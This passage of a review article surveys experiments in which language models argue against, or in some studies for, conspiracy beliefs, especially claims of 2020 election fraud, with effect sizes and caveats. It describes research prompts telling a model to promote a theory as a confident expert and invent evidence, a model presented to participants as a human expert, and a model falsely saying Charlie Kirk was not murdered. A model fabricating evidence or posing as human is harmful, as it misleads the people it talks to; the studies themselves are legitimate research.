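# Language models and political conspiracy theories: the evidence on correcting them and on producing them

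## What a conspiracy narrative is and how belief in one is measured

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to the text it receives. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Since 2024 psychologists have used these models in experiments on conspiracy theories, which they had long treated as a standard example of belief that resists evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking with a model for about eight minutes lowered people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they held. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and others found that a similar conversation raises confidence when the model is instructed to argue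 for the theory. Both findings bear on elections, since tens of millions of Americans believe that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Most of the election-specific experiments test that belief.

### What counts as a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory is a claim, contrary to the accepted account of an event, that powerful people secretly coordinated to bring it about. Psychologists mostly work with some version of the definition in Douglas and Sutton's *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (2023): two or more actors have coordinated in secret to achieve an outcome, and the public has an interest in knowing about it but does not know. The public-interest condition excludes trivial cases, such as friends planning a surprise party.

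This definition does not require the claim to be false. Guy Fawkes and his associates did plot to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, makes the same point with Watergate, the burglary and cover-up that ended Richard Nixon's presidency, and Iran-Contra, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Philosophers disagree about whether to call accounts of such cases conspiracy theories. Cassam (2023), in *Conspiracy Theories*, describes a neutral definition that covers any explanation citing a conspiracy as a main cause. It includes the accepted account of the 11 September attacks, since al-Qaeda planned them in secret. Cassam prefers a critical definition, which reserves the term for theories that are speculative, contrary to received opinion and "self-sealing", meaning that believers reinterpret evidence against the theory as the conspirators'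 work. Such theories are unlikely to be true, but the critical definition does not require them to be false either.

Douglas and Sutton take a middle position, holding that conspiracy theories are not necessarily false but are, as a group, more likely to be false than other beliefs. Whether a claim gets the label can also change with opinion. *Conspiracy Narratives as a Type of Social Myth* gives the example of the idea that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which many journalists and scientists first called a conspiracy theory and which was later considered seriously. In the 2026 experiments, participants chose their own theories. Costello and colleagues ran the claims through an automated fact-checker, which rated 91% false and 2% true. This rough count suggests that most claims given the label are false, but the label alone doesn't show that a particular claim is.

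An election fraud narrative is a connected story that someone secretly rigged an election, with culprits, a method and supposed evidence. Cassam contrasts this with what the political scientists Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum call "conspiracy without the theory", where a speaker says "Rigged!" and relies on repetition instead of evidence. Unlike such a slogan, a narrative contains particular claims about machines, ballots or officials that someone trying to correct the belief can check.

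### The 2020 fraud claims

Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in 2020 by 306 electoral votes to 232. Trump and his allies alleged that voting machines had deleted or switched votes, that election workers in Georgia had pulled suitcases of fraudulent ballots from under tables, and that paid "mules" had carried ballots to drop boxes in several states. *Lost, Not Stolen* (Danforth, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), a report by eight political conservatives, including former Republican senators and federal judges, examined all 64 lawsuits that Trump and his supporters had brought in six contested states. Judges dismissed 20 before a hearing on the merits, the plaintiffs withdrew 14, and courts heard 30 on the merits. Trump's side won one, in Pennsylvania, which involved far too few votes to change the result. In Arizona a judge found "no misconduct, no fraud, and no effect on the outcome", according to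 Ohio State University's *Key Cases Addressing Claims Concerning the 2020 Presidential Election*. Georgia recounted all five million of its ballots by hand, and Biden still won. A review commissioned by Arizona's Republican-led Senate found 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump. An Associated Press investigation, summarised in WHYY's *Trump's drumbeat of lies about the 2020 election keeps getting louder*, did find fraud, but fewer than 475 cases across the six states, where Biden's combined margin was 311,257 votes.

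The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is still investigating the 2020 election. In 2026 it seized ballots and other records from Fulton County, Georgia, and by July it had assigned 260 analysts to check records, according to Groves (2026), *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia's 2020 election*. In late November investigators interviewed the official who had overseen the county's count, according to Political Wire's *FBI Is Still Looking for Evidence That 2020 Was Rigged* (2026), and a judge ordered the county to give a digital copy of the seized records to the State Election Board, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). Because a sitting president promotes the claim that the election was stolen, it is awkward to define a conspiracy theory as a challenge to the *official* account. Douglas and Sutton anticipated this problem.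 They define the term against the publicly accepted account, whoever holds office, and name the alleged steal of 2020 as a case that their definition should include.

How many people appear to believe the 2020 election was stolen depends on how the question is asked. Reuters (2026) reported an April poll of 4,557 adults in which 63% of Republicans, 21% of independents and 9% of Democrats accepted the claim. In June, YouGov's *Half of Republicans say 2020 presidential election was rigged* (2026) put the share at 50% of Republicans, 9% of Democrats and 28% of all Americans. The difference among Republicans probably comes partly from the wording and the answer options. Two months of news is a less likely explanation, because Reuters describes the Republican figure as largely unchanged in recent years. In a 2026 Politico survey that Democracy Docket's *Poll* describes, only 39% held without reservation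 that nobody stole the 2020 election, and voters disagreed widely about what stealing an election would involve. A poll answer is therefore an imprecise measure of whether a conversation has changed someone's mind.

### Why psychologists expected facts to fail

Until recently, the dominant explanations of conspiracy belief treated evidence as a minor factor. Douglas and Sutton review a large literature that traces such beliefs to unmet needs to have knowledge and certainty, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of oneself and one's group. Studies link conspiracy belief to feelings of powerlessness and anxiety, and people more readily accept theories that accuse their political opponents. If a belief serves one of these needs, a fact that undermines it is a threat, so the holder has a reason to ignore it. Psychologists call ignoring evidence for such reasons motivated reasoning.

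Belief in election fraud looks hard to correct on this view, because it is tied to party loyalty and the experience of losing. Some research suggests that people believe more conspiracy theories when their party is out of power. That cannot fully explain beliefs about 2020, since belief among Republicans barely changed after Trump returned to office. But the results of earlier corrections did fit the pessimistic view. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports a fact-based treatment that worked, but describes beliefs about election integrity as having resisted every previous one.

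In 2024 Costello and colleagues suggested that earlier corrections may instead have failed because they were too generic. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong or misread, and two believers in the same theory may rely on quite different evidence, so a standard leaflet misses most of what any one of them finds convincing. A language model can draw on a wide store of information to answer the particular points a person raises. These tailored answers should work if the earlier corrections were too generic, but should fail about as badly as leaflets did if unmet needs make believers impervious to evidence.

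### The standard experiment

The experiment that they built to test this has become the template for the field. It runs in five steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory in their own words and gives the evidence or experiences behind their view of it.
2. A language model condenses the description into a short statement. This is the *focal belief*, the one claim that the conversation will be about.
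3. The participant rates the statement on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).
4. The participant chats with a model, which already has the written explanation as its opening message and so can start from the person's own reasons. In 2024 the chat had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. In 2026 participants sent four or five messages.
5. The participant rates the same statement again.

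Older studies mostly asked people how far they agreed with statements that the researchers had written. The newer method measures belief in a claim that the person actually holds, but the drawback is that everyone rates a different statement. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, used both methods to study Republicans with doubts about the 2020 election. Participants rated a summary of their own claim and also rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the outcome of the election. The two answers can differ. Someone might be 90% sure that officials in one city mishandled late ballots but only 60% sure that fraud decided the presidency, and a conversation about the ballots could change the first figure without changing the second.

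Researchers also choose which participants to include, and that choice affects what they can conclude. The 2024 study analysed only believers, meaning people who rated their theory above the midpoint. The 2026 study kept only people who rated theirs between 25 and 75, so that their ratings had room to rise or fall.

### Points, percent and net effect

If belief falls after the chat, some of the fall may have nothing to do with the model's arguments. People who gave an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, which is called regression to the mean. Spelling out one's reasons may itself weaken confidence, and so might a few minutes of pleasant conversation on any topic. To separate these influences from the effect of the arguments, researchers randomly assign participants to either the treatment or a control conversation on an unrelated topic. In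 one experiment, Hopkins and colleagues had the control model debate whether cats or dogs make better companions, and told it to argue for whichever animal the participant liked less. The control group therefore also talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, but not about elections.

In an invented example, both groups start at an average belief score of 80. After the conversations, the treated group averages 64 and the control group 79, a difference of 15 points.

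| | Before | After | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 80 | 64 | −16 | −20% |
| Control group | 80 | 79 | −1 | −1.25% |
| Net of control | | | −15 | −18.75% |

The *before-and-after change* in the treated group is 16 points, or 20% of the starting level. The *net effect* is 15 points, which is how much more the treated group's ratings fell than the control group's, and it is the better estimate of the arguments' effect. Published figures usually come from a regression that makes the same comparison but also adjusts for each person's first rating.

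When studies start from different levels of belief, it is safer to compare their results in points than in percentages. A fall of 16 points is 20% for believers who start at 80 and 29% for undecided people who start at 55, which was about the average starting level in the first of the 2026 experiments.

The 2026 study had no control conversation. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier work had found almost no change in control groups (in the two 2024 experiments, belief in those groups fell by about 1% and 3%), and they compared people who heard the case for a theory with people who heard the case against it. This is reasonable, but it could slightly bias a comparison of the two directions. If answering twice lowered every rating by one point, and the arguments moved belief by exactly 12 points in each direction, the data would show a rise of 11 and a fall of 13. Correction would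 look two points stronger than promotion even though the two were equal, so a difference that small is weak evidence that one is stronger.

A control conversation also cannot rule out that some treated participants change their ratings out of politeness, because they know which view the model was arguing for. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this is a minor problem in online experiments, and the 2024 study recontacted participants after ten days and two months, when they had less reason to be polite.

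### How one model can argue either side

In these experiments, a model's arguments depend largely on its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that its deployer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The 2024 prompt instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" the participant that the theory was wrong. In three of the four 2026 experiments, the prompt for promoting a theory instructed the model to build the most compelling case that the theory was true, argue as a confident expert, and invent evidence if that helped. The prompt for arguing against the theory differed only in which side the model was to take. Researchers call the two kinds of conversation "debunking" and "bunking"; plainer names are *correction dialogue* and *promotion dialogue*.

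The same model can argue for or against a conspiracy theory because its training data contain arguments on every side of most questions, and because developers train models to follow instructions. Neither restricts the model to arguing for true conclusions. Developers add *guardrails*, the further training and filters that make a model decline harmful requests. These can block dialogues that promote a conspiracy theory without blocking those that correct one, if the developer has treated arguing for a conspiracy theory as a harm.

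## Experiments in which a model argues against conspiracy beliefs

### The 2024 study

Most of what researchers know about correction dialogues builds on two experiments that Costello and colleagues published in 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and recruited American adults from CloudResearch Connect, an online panel of paid survey takers. In the first experiment, 1,055 people completed the opening questions, and 72% of them believed a conspiracy theory they could describe. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of these believers to discuss their theory with the model and the other 40% to discuss the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. All of them knew they were talking to an AI.

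Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the treated group, belief fell by about 21% from its starting level, and 27% of participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, on the side of disbelief, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, which was larger and asked about conspiracy theories less bluntly, the net fall was 12.3 points. In a supplementary sample from Lucid, a panel whose members pay less attention to surveys, belief fell by 11 points.

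Psychologists often compare treatments in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread. The two main effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, whereas earlier interventions against conspiracy beliefs averaged 0.16. Part of this gap arises because participants all had to score at least 50, which narrows the spread of ratings and makes a given fall equal to more standard deviations. The effect of 16.8 points equals 1.15 standard deviations because the standard deviation is about 15 points. If it were 25 points, the same fall would be 0.67 standard deviations. Points are therefore the safer unit here, although even 0.67 is several times the earlier average.

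The arguments also reduced belief among people strongly attached to their theories, though by less. Among participants who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, the net fall was 5.8 points. It was 9.1 points among the tenth of participants who believed nearly every conspiracy theory on a list of 15. Belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 election, which the next section covers, fell by 10.6 points. Belief fell more among people with greater trust in AI or public institutions.

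The participants were an unusual audience, paid survey-takers who had agreed to read and write for about half an hour. None of them had to seek out a chatbot that would contradict them, which committed believers may rarely do. Costello and colleagues also point out that they did not test people who are active in conspiracy groups. Their results apply to ordinary Americans who hold a conspiracy belief, sometimes firmly, and are willing to spend eight minutes discussing it.

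### Other beliefs, actions and accuracy

Arguing about one conspiracy theory seems to make people a little more sceptical of others. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the chat. Average belief in the theories the chat had not covered fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Most people already doubted most of these theories, which left little room for a fall. For theories that a participant had rated above the midpoint, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group.

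All of these figures are self-reports. Treated participants also said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly, but it was low from the start. The researchers tried to observe something closer to real behaviour by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory, which the participant could sign or refuse. The attempt failed. Other readers judged 404 of these petitions and found that only about half opposed the theory at all. For someone who believed that the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition for more openness about aliens. The study therefore has no evidence that anyone acted differently afterwards.

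The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine the model's claims in example conversations on the 11 main topics. Of 128 claims, the fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias. This is reassuring, but the claims are a small sample from more than a thousand conversations. About 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but the group was so small that the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

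### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors investigated after learning that some published values were hard to reproduce, and they reported both problems to the journal. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that no finding or conclusion would change.

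On 29 September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected records to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024).

| | Original paper | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the first experiment | 774 | 748 |
| Participants in the second experiment | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Believers reported in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 with ratings before and after |
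| Average fall in belief | about 20% | about 20% |
| Effect at two months | remained | remained |

The second experiment lost about 13% of its participants, so its estimates have probably changed somewhat. The archive's summary does not give the corrected effects in points, so the 16.8 and 12.3 above are the original values. The authors have deposited corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, but in June *Science* was still evaluating their reanalysis, and it is unclear whether the journal has since published a formal correction.

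Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so this is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Later experiments with new participants, which the errors in the 2024 dataset could not have affected, also found falls in belief of similar size. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored most of these studies, and if their standard procedure exaggerates belief change, repeating it would not reveal the problem.

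### Which part of the conversation matters

A chat with a model is longer than a leaflet, answers the person's own points, goes back and forth, and comes from a machine that people may consider neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these features by changing them one at a time. Their first experiment compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,290 believers (1,297 in an earlier preprint). Average belief started at about 82.

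| Version | Average fall in points |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the chat as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers warn that the AI will try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| Rated statement leaves out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Person rates the belief before setting out the evidence | 10.3 |
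| Model persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Two of these versions test whether the ratings measure belief in the theory itself. In the standard procedure, the statement that participants rate often includes their own evidence, so someone could lower their rating after conceding a detail while still believing the theory. Removing the evidence from the statement did not shrink the effect, which makes that explanation unlikely.

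Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version, the model still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied much more on stories and somewhat more on appeals to empathy. This is good evidence that factual argument produces most of the effect. The evidence on the other features is weaker, because each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. For example, a warning about the AI's aims might reduce the effect by two points, which is too little to detect with a sample of this size.

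The second experiment tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 believers, and added a control conversation and a version in which the model sent a single tailored message. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 13.1 points after a full conversation and by 10.3 after the single message. The single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%), so most of the effect didn't depend on back-and-forth discussion, though discussion may help a little.

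These results count against the idea that people simply defer to a machine. So does a pooled analysis of 2,594 people by Costello and colleagues, in which belief fell by 10.7 points even among those with fairly low trust in AI. They also tested whether a belief is harder to change when a person's friends and family share it, as theories of group loyalty would predict. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family shared the belief most widely, the net fall was 7.3 points, compared with an average of 13.1. But across the whole sample, the relationship between how widely the belief was shared and how far it fell was too weak to distinguish from chance.

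Research on other kinds of correction also supports using specific evidence. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis by Stasielowicz, who found that examining the dates, timelines and numbers in a theory works better than encouraging general scepticism. Giving people another explanation of the event also appears to help.

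### Whether it matters that the speaker is a machine

If people are persuaded mostly by the facts, the same facts should persuade equally well from a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 participants and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, though the model wrote every message. Neither the label nor instructing the model to write in a more human style made a detectable difference. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones. The study had no control conversation, so these are before-and-after changes.

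The deception did not work on everyone. In the expert group, 45% of participants later wrote about the speaker as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. In addition, 47.5% of the expert group and 42.7% of the AI group quit before the end. Boissin and colleagues still found no difference between the labels when they assumed everyone who quit had kept their original belief.

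A separate team at Radboud University in the Netherlands and the University of Erfurt in Germany got a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. They expected belief to fall more when the speaker was labeled as an AI. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they believed they were talking to a human. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom.

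Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, or are warier of it on medical subjects. They may also have widened the gap by excluding 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade in general, so removing them could make the human label look more effective. The label affected only the size of the fall in belief. The 7.9-point fall with an openly labelled AI matters more for judging the 2024 study, because it was found by researchers who had no part in that study.

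### Antisemitic theories and the problem of politeness

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a hard test for factual correction because they are centuries old and prejudice gives people a reason to hold on to them. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, including the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

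Participants gave very different reasons for the same belief. Among the 112 people who discussed the "Great Replacement", a theory about a plot to replace white populations, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person. This fits the suggestion that standard leaflets are too generic. A model that could answer these individual reasons lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to a control chat, about as much as in the 2024 experiments. Belief fell somewhat less among participants who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly.

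The study also tested whether participants reported less belief out of politeness, which researchers call a demand effect. A third group had the control chat and then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This message made the desired answer obvious without giving any evidence. The full conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the message did, so politeness does not explain most of the effect. Hopkins and colleagues made a similar comparison in their election experiments, and the conversations again had a larger effect than a bare statement.

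The check is imperfect because someone who has just spent several minutes with a patient, well-informed speaker may feel more pressure to concede than someone who has read one blunt message.

The conversations did not improve attitudes towards Jews across the whole sample, but among the 266 participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably at the start, favourability rose 7.3 points more than in the control group. Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy beliefs help cause the prejudice. That is plausible, but the conversations may also have affected attitudes in other ways.

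### Theories about events that have just happened

A few days after an event, a model has almost no published rebuttals to draw on, whereas it has decades of them for the Kennedy assassination. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested correction dialogues this soon after an event. The first ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and 472 of its 789 participants held a conspiratorial view of the shooting. The second, with 1,042 believers, began six days after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

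Participants discussed the event with a version of Google's Gemini model, discussed cats and dogs with it, or read a fact sheet with 15 checked and sourced items. Compared with the chat about cats and dogs, the conversations about the event lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the fact sheet, they lowered it by 5.6 and 6.5 points, which implies that the fact sheet alone lowered belief by only about one point. A single tailored message worked well in the mechanism study, so the fact sheet was probably less effective more because it didn't address each person's reasons than because it wasn't a conversation.

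In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the conversation about the event while nobody abandoned the fact sheet, which makes the comparison between the two less certain. When Costello and colleagues assumed the worst case, that those who left would have been the least persuaded, they could no longer rule out that the two treatments were equally effective. In the Kirk experiment, the result held under the same test.

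Belief fell about half as much as it did for older theories. The samples included people who were unsure whether there had been a plot, so belief had less room to fall, and a shortage of facts may also have limited the effect. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model used less factual argument than in conversations about classic theories and more often urged caution, recommended credible sources and asked questions. Belief still fell, which qualifies the finding that only facts work. Pointing out that there is no evidence for a plot may be enough when believers have little evidence of their own.

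New events also make the model less reliable. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, its replies included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. The fact-checker in the 2024 study found no false claims, but those conversations were mostly about events that writers had covered for years.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2024 study, belief in the focal theory changed by an estimated 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and two months later, and the confidence interval excludes a rebound of more than about 2.3 points. However, 32% of the treated group had dropped out by then. If all of them had returned to their original view, the effect in the first experiment would still have been roughly 11 points, instead of 16.8. Belief in other theories, which had also fallen, was still 2.5 points below its starting level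 after two months.

Rabb and colleagues found more decay after about five weeks. Average belief in the antisemitic theories fell from 82 before the conversation to 67 just after it, then rose to 70 at the follow-up, so 80% of the initial fall seemed to remain. But belief in the control group had also fallen by then, so the effect relative to that group shrank further. Using their preferred method, which predicts each person's later change from their immediate change, the researchers estimated that 49% of the effect survived. Random variation in people's answers lowers this estimate, so the true share may lie between 49% and 80%.

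The evidence is mixed on whether correcting one conspiracy theory also protects people against the next, which would make the correction a form of prebunking (refuting a false claim before people meet it). Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property, and Costello and colleagues surveyed 270 of the believers from their first experiment. Those who had discussed the earlier attempt with the model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the new one would stay hidden.

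The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger, with 872 believers, and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. The earlier conversation made almost no difference (0.5 points) to belief in conspiracy theories about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. Belief in conspiracy theories generally was 3.3 points lower, but this difference shrank to 2.3 points and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. The follow-up deserves more weight because of its size and registered plan, so any protection against new theories is probably small.

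## Experiments on belief in election fraud

In the 2024 study, people who chose to talk about fraud in the 2020 election ended up 10.6 points less confident in their claim. That was less than the average for all topics, but still a large change. Hopkins and colleagues later published two experiments on this belief alone and found much smaller effects, of about 3 or 4 points. An experiment that refuted election rumours just before the 2024 vote produced an effect of about the same size. Either beliefs about election fraud are harder to change than most conspiracy theories, or something in the design of these experiments makes them look that way.

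### Two experiments on the 2020 election

Hopkins and colleagues ran both experiments before the 2024 presidential election. They recruited Republicans from the Lucid panel who endorsed a claim of fraud, and their main analyses cover 1,170 people in the first experiment and 598 in the second. The participants were 56 years old on average, and 87% had voted for Trump in 2020. Each had one of four kinds of conversation:

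- GPT-4 Turbo argued against the fraud claim with information that answered the person's own reasons.
- GPT-4 Turbo fitted its arguments to the person's values, which the person had described earlier, without letting on that it knew them. Only the first experiment included this version.
- GPT-4o told the person that the claim was false, with instructions not to use counterevidence or reasoning.
- GPT-4 Turbo debated cats and dogs. Only the second experiment included this version.

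The first experiment therefore compares tailored arguments with a bare contradiction, and the second compares them with an unrelated chat. Hopkins and colleagues had registered in advance which participants they would analyse, but their primary results come from a different sample, in which most of the effects are larger. The table gives both sets of estimates, in points. Asterisks mark effects statistically distinguishable from zero.

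| Comparison | Fraud changed the result (registered sample) | Fraud changed the result (primary results) | Own claim (registered sample) | Own claim (primary results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: facts against bare statement | −2.5* | −3.7* | −2.4* | −4.1* |
| First experiment: values against bare statement | −2.0 | −2.4* | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| Second experiment: facts against cats and dogs | −2.8* | −3.6* | −3.1* | −4.4* |
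| Second experiment: bare statement against cats and dogs | −3.3* | −2.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The registered figures deserve more weight because nobody could have chosen that sample after seeing the results, but both sets of figures lead to the same conclusion. Tailored facts lowered belief in fraud by a few points, from about 80, so most participants still believed that fraud had decided the election. The difference in effect between these facts and arguments fitted to people's values was too small to distinguish from chance.

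Oddly, in the second experiment the bare statement lowered belief that fraud had changed the outcome about as much as the facts did, but it did not change people's confidence in their own claim. Perhaps people who are flatly contradicted soften their answer to a general question, out of politeness or brief doubt, but keep believing the specific claim they wrote out and explained. The effect on the general question may also be chance, since the estimate in the primary results is smaller and not significant. Either way, people's ratings of their own claims are better evidence that facts matter. In the primary results, the facts lowered those ratings more than the bare statement did, by 4.6 points in the second experiment and 4.1 in the first.

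In the first experiment, 15% of those who had the factual argument in a chat window dropped out, compared with 7% of those who got the bare statement in the same format. If the people who left were the ones most annoyed at being contradicted, the results would overstate how persuasive the facts were. Hopkins and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original rating. The effect of facts on belief that fraud changed the result was then 3.7 points in the first experiment and 2.9 in the second, so dropout does not account for it. In the second experiment, dropout was also fairly even across groups, at 12% to 15%.

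Correcting beliefs about 2020 did not clearly improve trust in the next election. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether officials would count the 2024 votes fairly. After the factual conversation, distrust was 0.08 points higher than in the comparison group in the first experiment and 0.10 points lower in the second, and neither difference was significant. The conversations also did not detectably change how likely people said they were to vote, but the average answer was already above 90 out of 100.

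The strongest deniers seem to have changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else, which is notable because psychologists have often described such people as unreachable. Hopkins and colleagues report in their abstract that the strongest deniers changed most, but their detailed results do not consistently support this. In the first experiment, facts lowered belief in outcome-changing fraud by 4.2 points among the strongest deniers and 3.3 among the others. In the second, the drops were 4.1 and 3.3. Both gaps are much smaller than their margins of error. For people's own claims, the strongest deniers moved more than the others in the first experiment (6.2 points against 2.8) but less in the second (2.9 against 5.2). Another analysis of the first experiment used the full range of starting beliefs and found that facts had less effect on belief in outcome-changing fraud as initial belief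 rose.

### A small study that found no change

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, reports an experiment with 25 people who had supported Trump in 2020. A chatbot built on GPT-4o discussed election fraud with 15 of them and the best genre of music with the other 10. Average confidence in the fraud claim was 81.7 before the conversation and 81.9 after it, and most people gave the same rating both times.

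This result is compatible with those of Hopkins and colleagues. A few participants' scores changed a lot, including one that fell by 40 points and another that rose by 20. With only 15 people, this variation gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a true fall of 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

The chatbot also seems to have been a weak persuader. Conway had programmed it to ask open questions and encourage reflection, and some participants complained that it never offered any evidence. One wrote that the "AI only asked me questions." In the mechanism experiment described in the previous section, removing facts and reasoning cut the effect by about two thirds, so a chatbot that mostly asks questions would probably have little effect on any topic. Conway attributes the failure on fraud largely to identity and mistrust, but nobody in the music group changed their favourite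 genre either, which suggests that the chatbot was at least part of the problem.

### Refuting rumours before an election

The studies above all tried to change a belief that people had held for years. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) instead tried to counter rumors before people came to believe them. The study surveyed 5,432 registered American voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024, and reached 4,385 of them again in the week after the election.

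The experiment dealt with two topics. One was voter rolls, with rumours about dead people and 150-year-olds who were still registered. The other was voting by non-citizens, with rumours that it had swung or could swing results in Arizona and Nevada. Each participant went through four steps:

1. The participant rated several rumours and their confidence in the election.
2. The participant received either a refutation of the rumours on one topic or placebo material about voting plans and the voting rights of people with felony convictions. GPT-4o had written all of it. About nine in ten participants got the material from a chatbot and the rest read it as an article.
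3. Everyone read two real published articles that promoted the rumours on their topic.
4. The participant answered the same questions again.

Linegar and colleagues used scales from 0 to 10, so their results are multiplied by ten here to make them comparable with the other experiments. Agreement with the rumours initially averaged 47 points, with Democrats at about 25, independents at 44 and Republicans at 70. After participants read the articles, agreement rose by 1.9 points in the placebo group and fell by 1.3 points in the treated group. The full analysis estimates that the refutation reduced agreement by 3.2 points relative to the placebo. At the second survey, one to three weeks later, the effect was 2.0 points and still statistically significant.

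"Prebunking" describes this experiment only loosely, because people who rate a rumour at 70 out of 100 have presumably already come across it or something close to it. For many of the Republicans, the treatment was an ordinary correction followed by a reminder of the rumour.

The refutation also lowered belief in rumours on the topic a participant had *not* been assigned, by 4.8 points immediately and 4.4 after the election. Linegar and colleagues conclude that it built a broader resistance to election rumours. That is possible, but it is strange for a refutation to work at least as well on claims it never mentioned. Some participants may have guessed the study's purpose and rated every rumour they saw as less believable. The persistence of the effect after the election is some evidence against this, because by then participants had less reason to remember which answer the researchers wanted.

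The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article, but it did not. In one comparison, the article lowered belief in the assigned rumours by 6.1 points and the chatbot by 2.7. The article group had only 624 people, so the gap is barely distinguishable from chance and may be exaggerated. The estimates for confidence in the national election favoured the chatbot, with a gain of 1.6 points compared with none for the article.

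The chatbot may have done poorly for two reasons. First, it followed a script in which one component classified the user's message, another tracked which question came next, and a third wrote the reply from the prepared refutation. It could answer follow-up questions, but unlike the chatbots in the 2024 study, it did not build its case around the person's own reasons. Second, many people hardly used it, and 31% of those sent to it wrote fewer than three messages. When Linegar and colleagues left out people who had barely looked at the material in either format, the effect rose from 3.2 to 4.6 points. The higher figure is less reliable, because people who stay in a conversation may differ from those who leave, and slightly fewer people stayed with the refutation than with the placebo. For an election office with a small budget, a plain article looks like the sensible choice until someone shows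 that a chatbot adds enough to justify its cost.

### How winning and losing change trust

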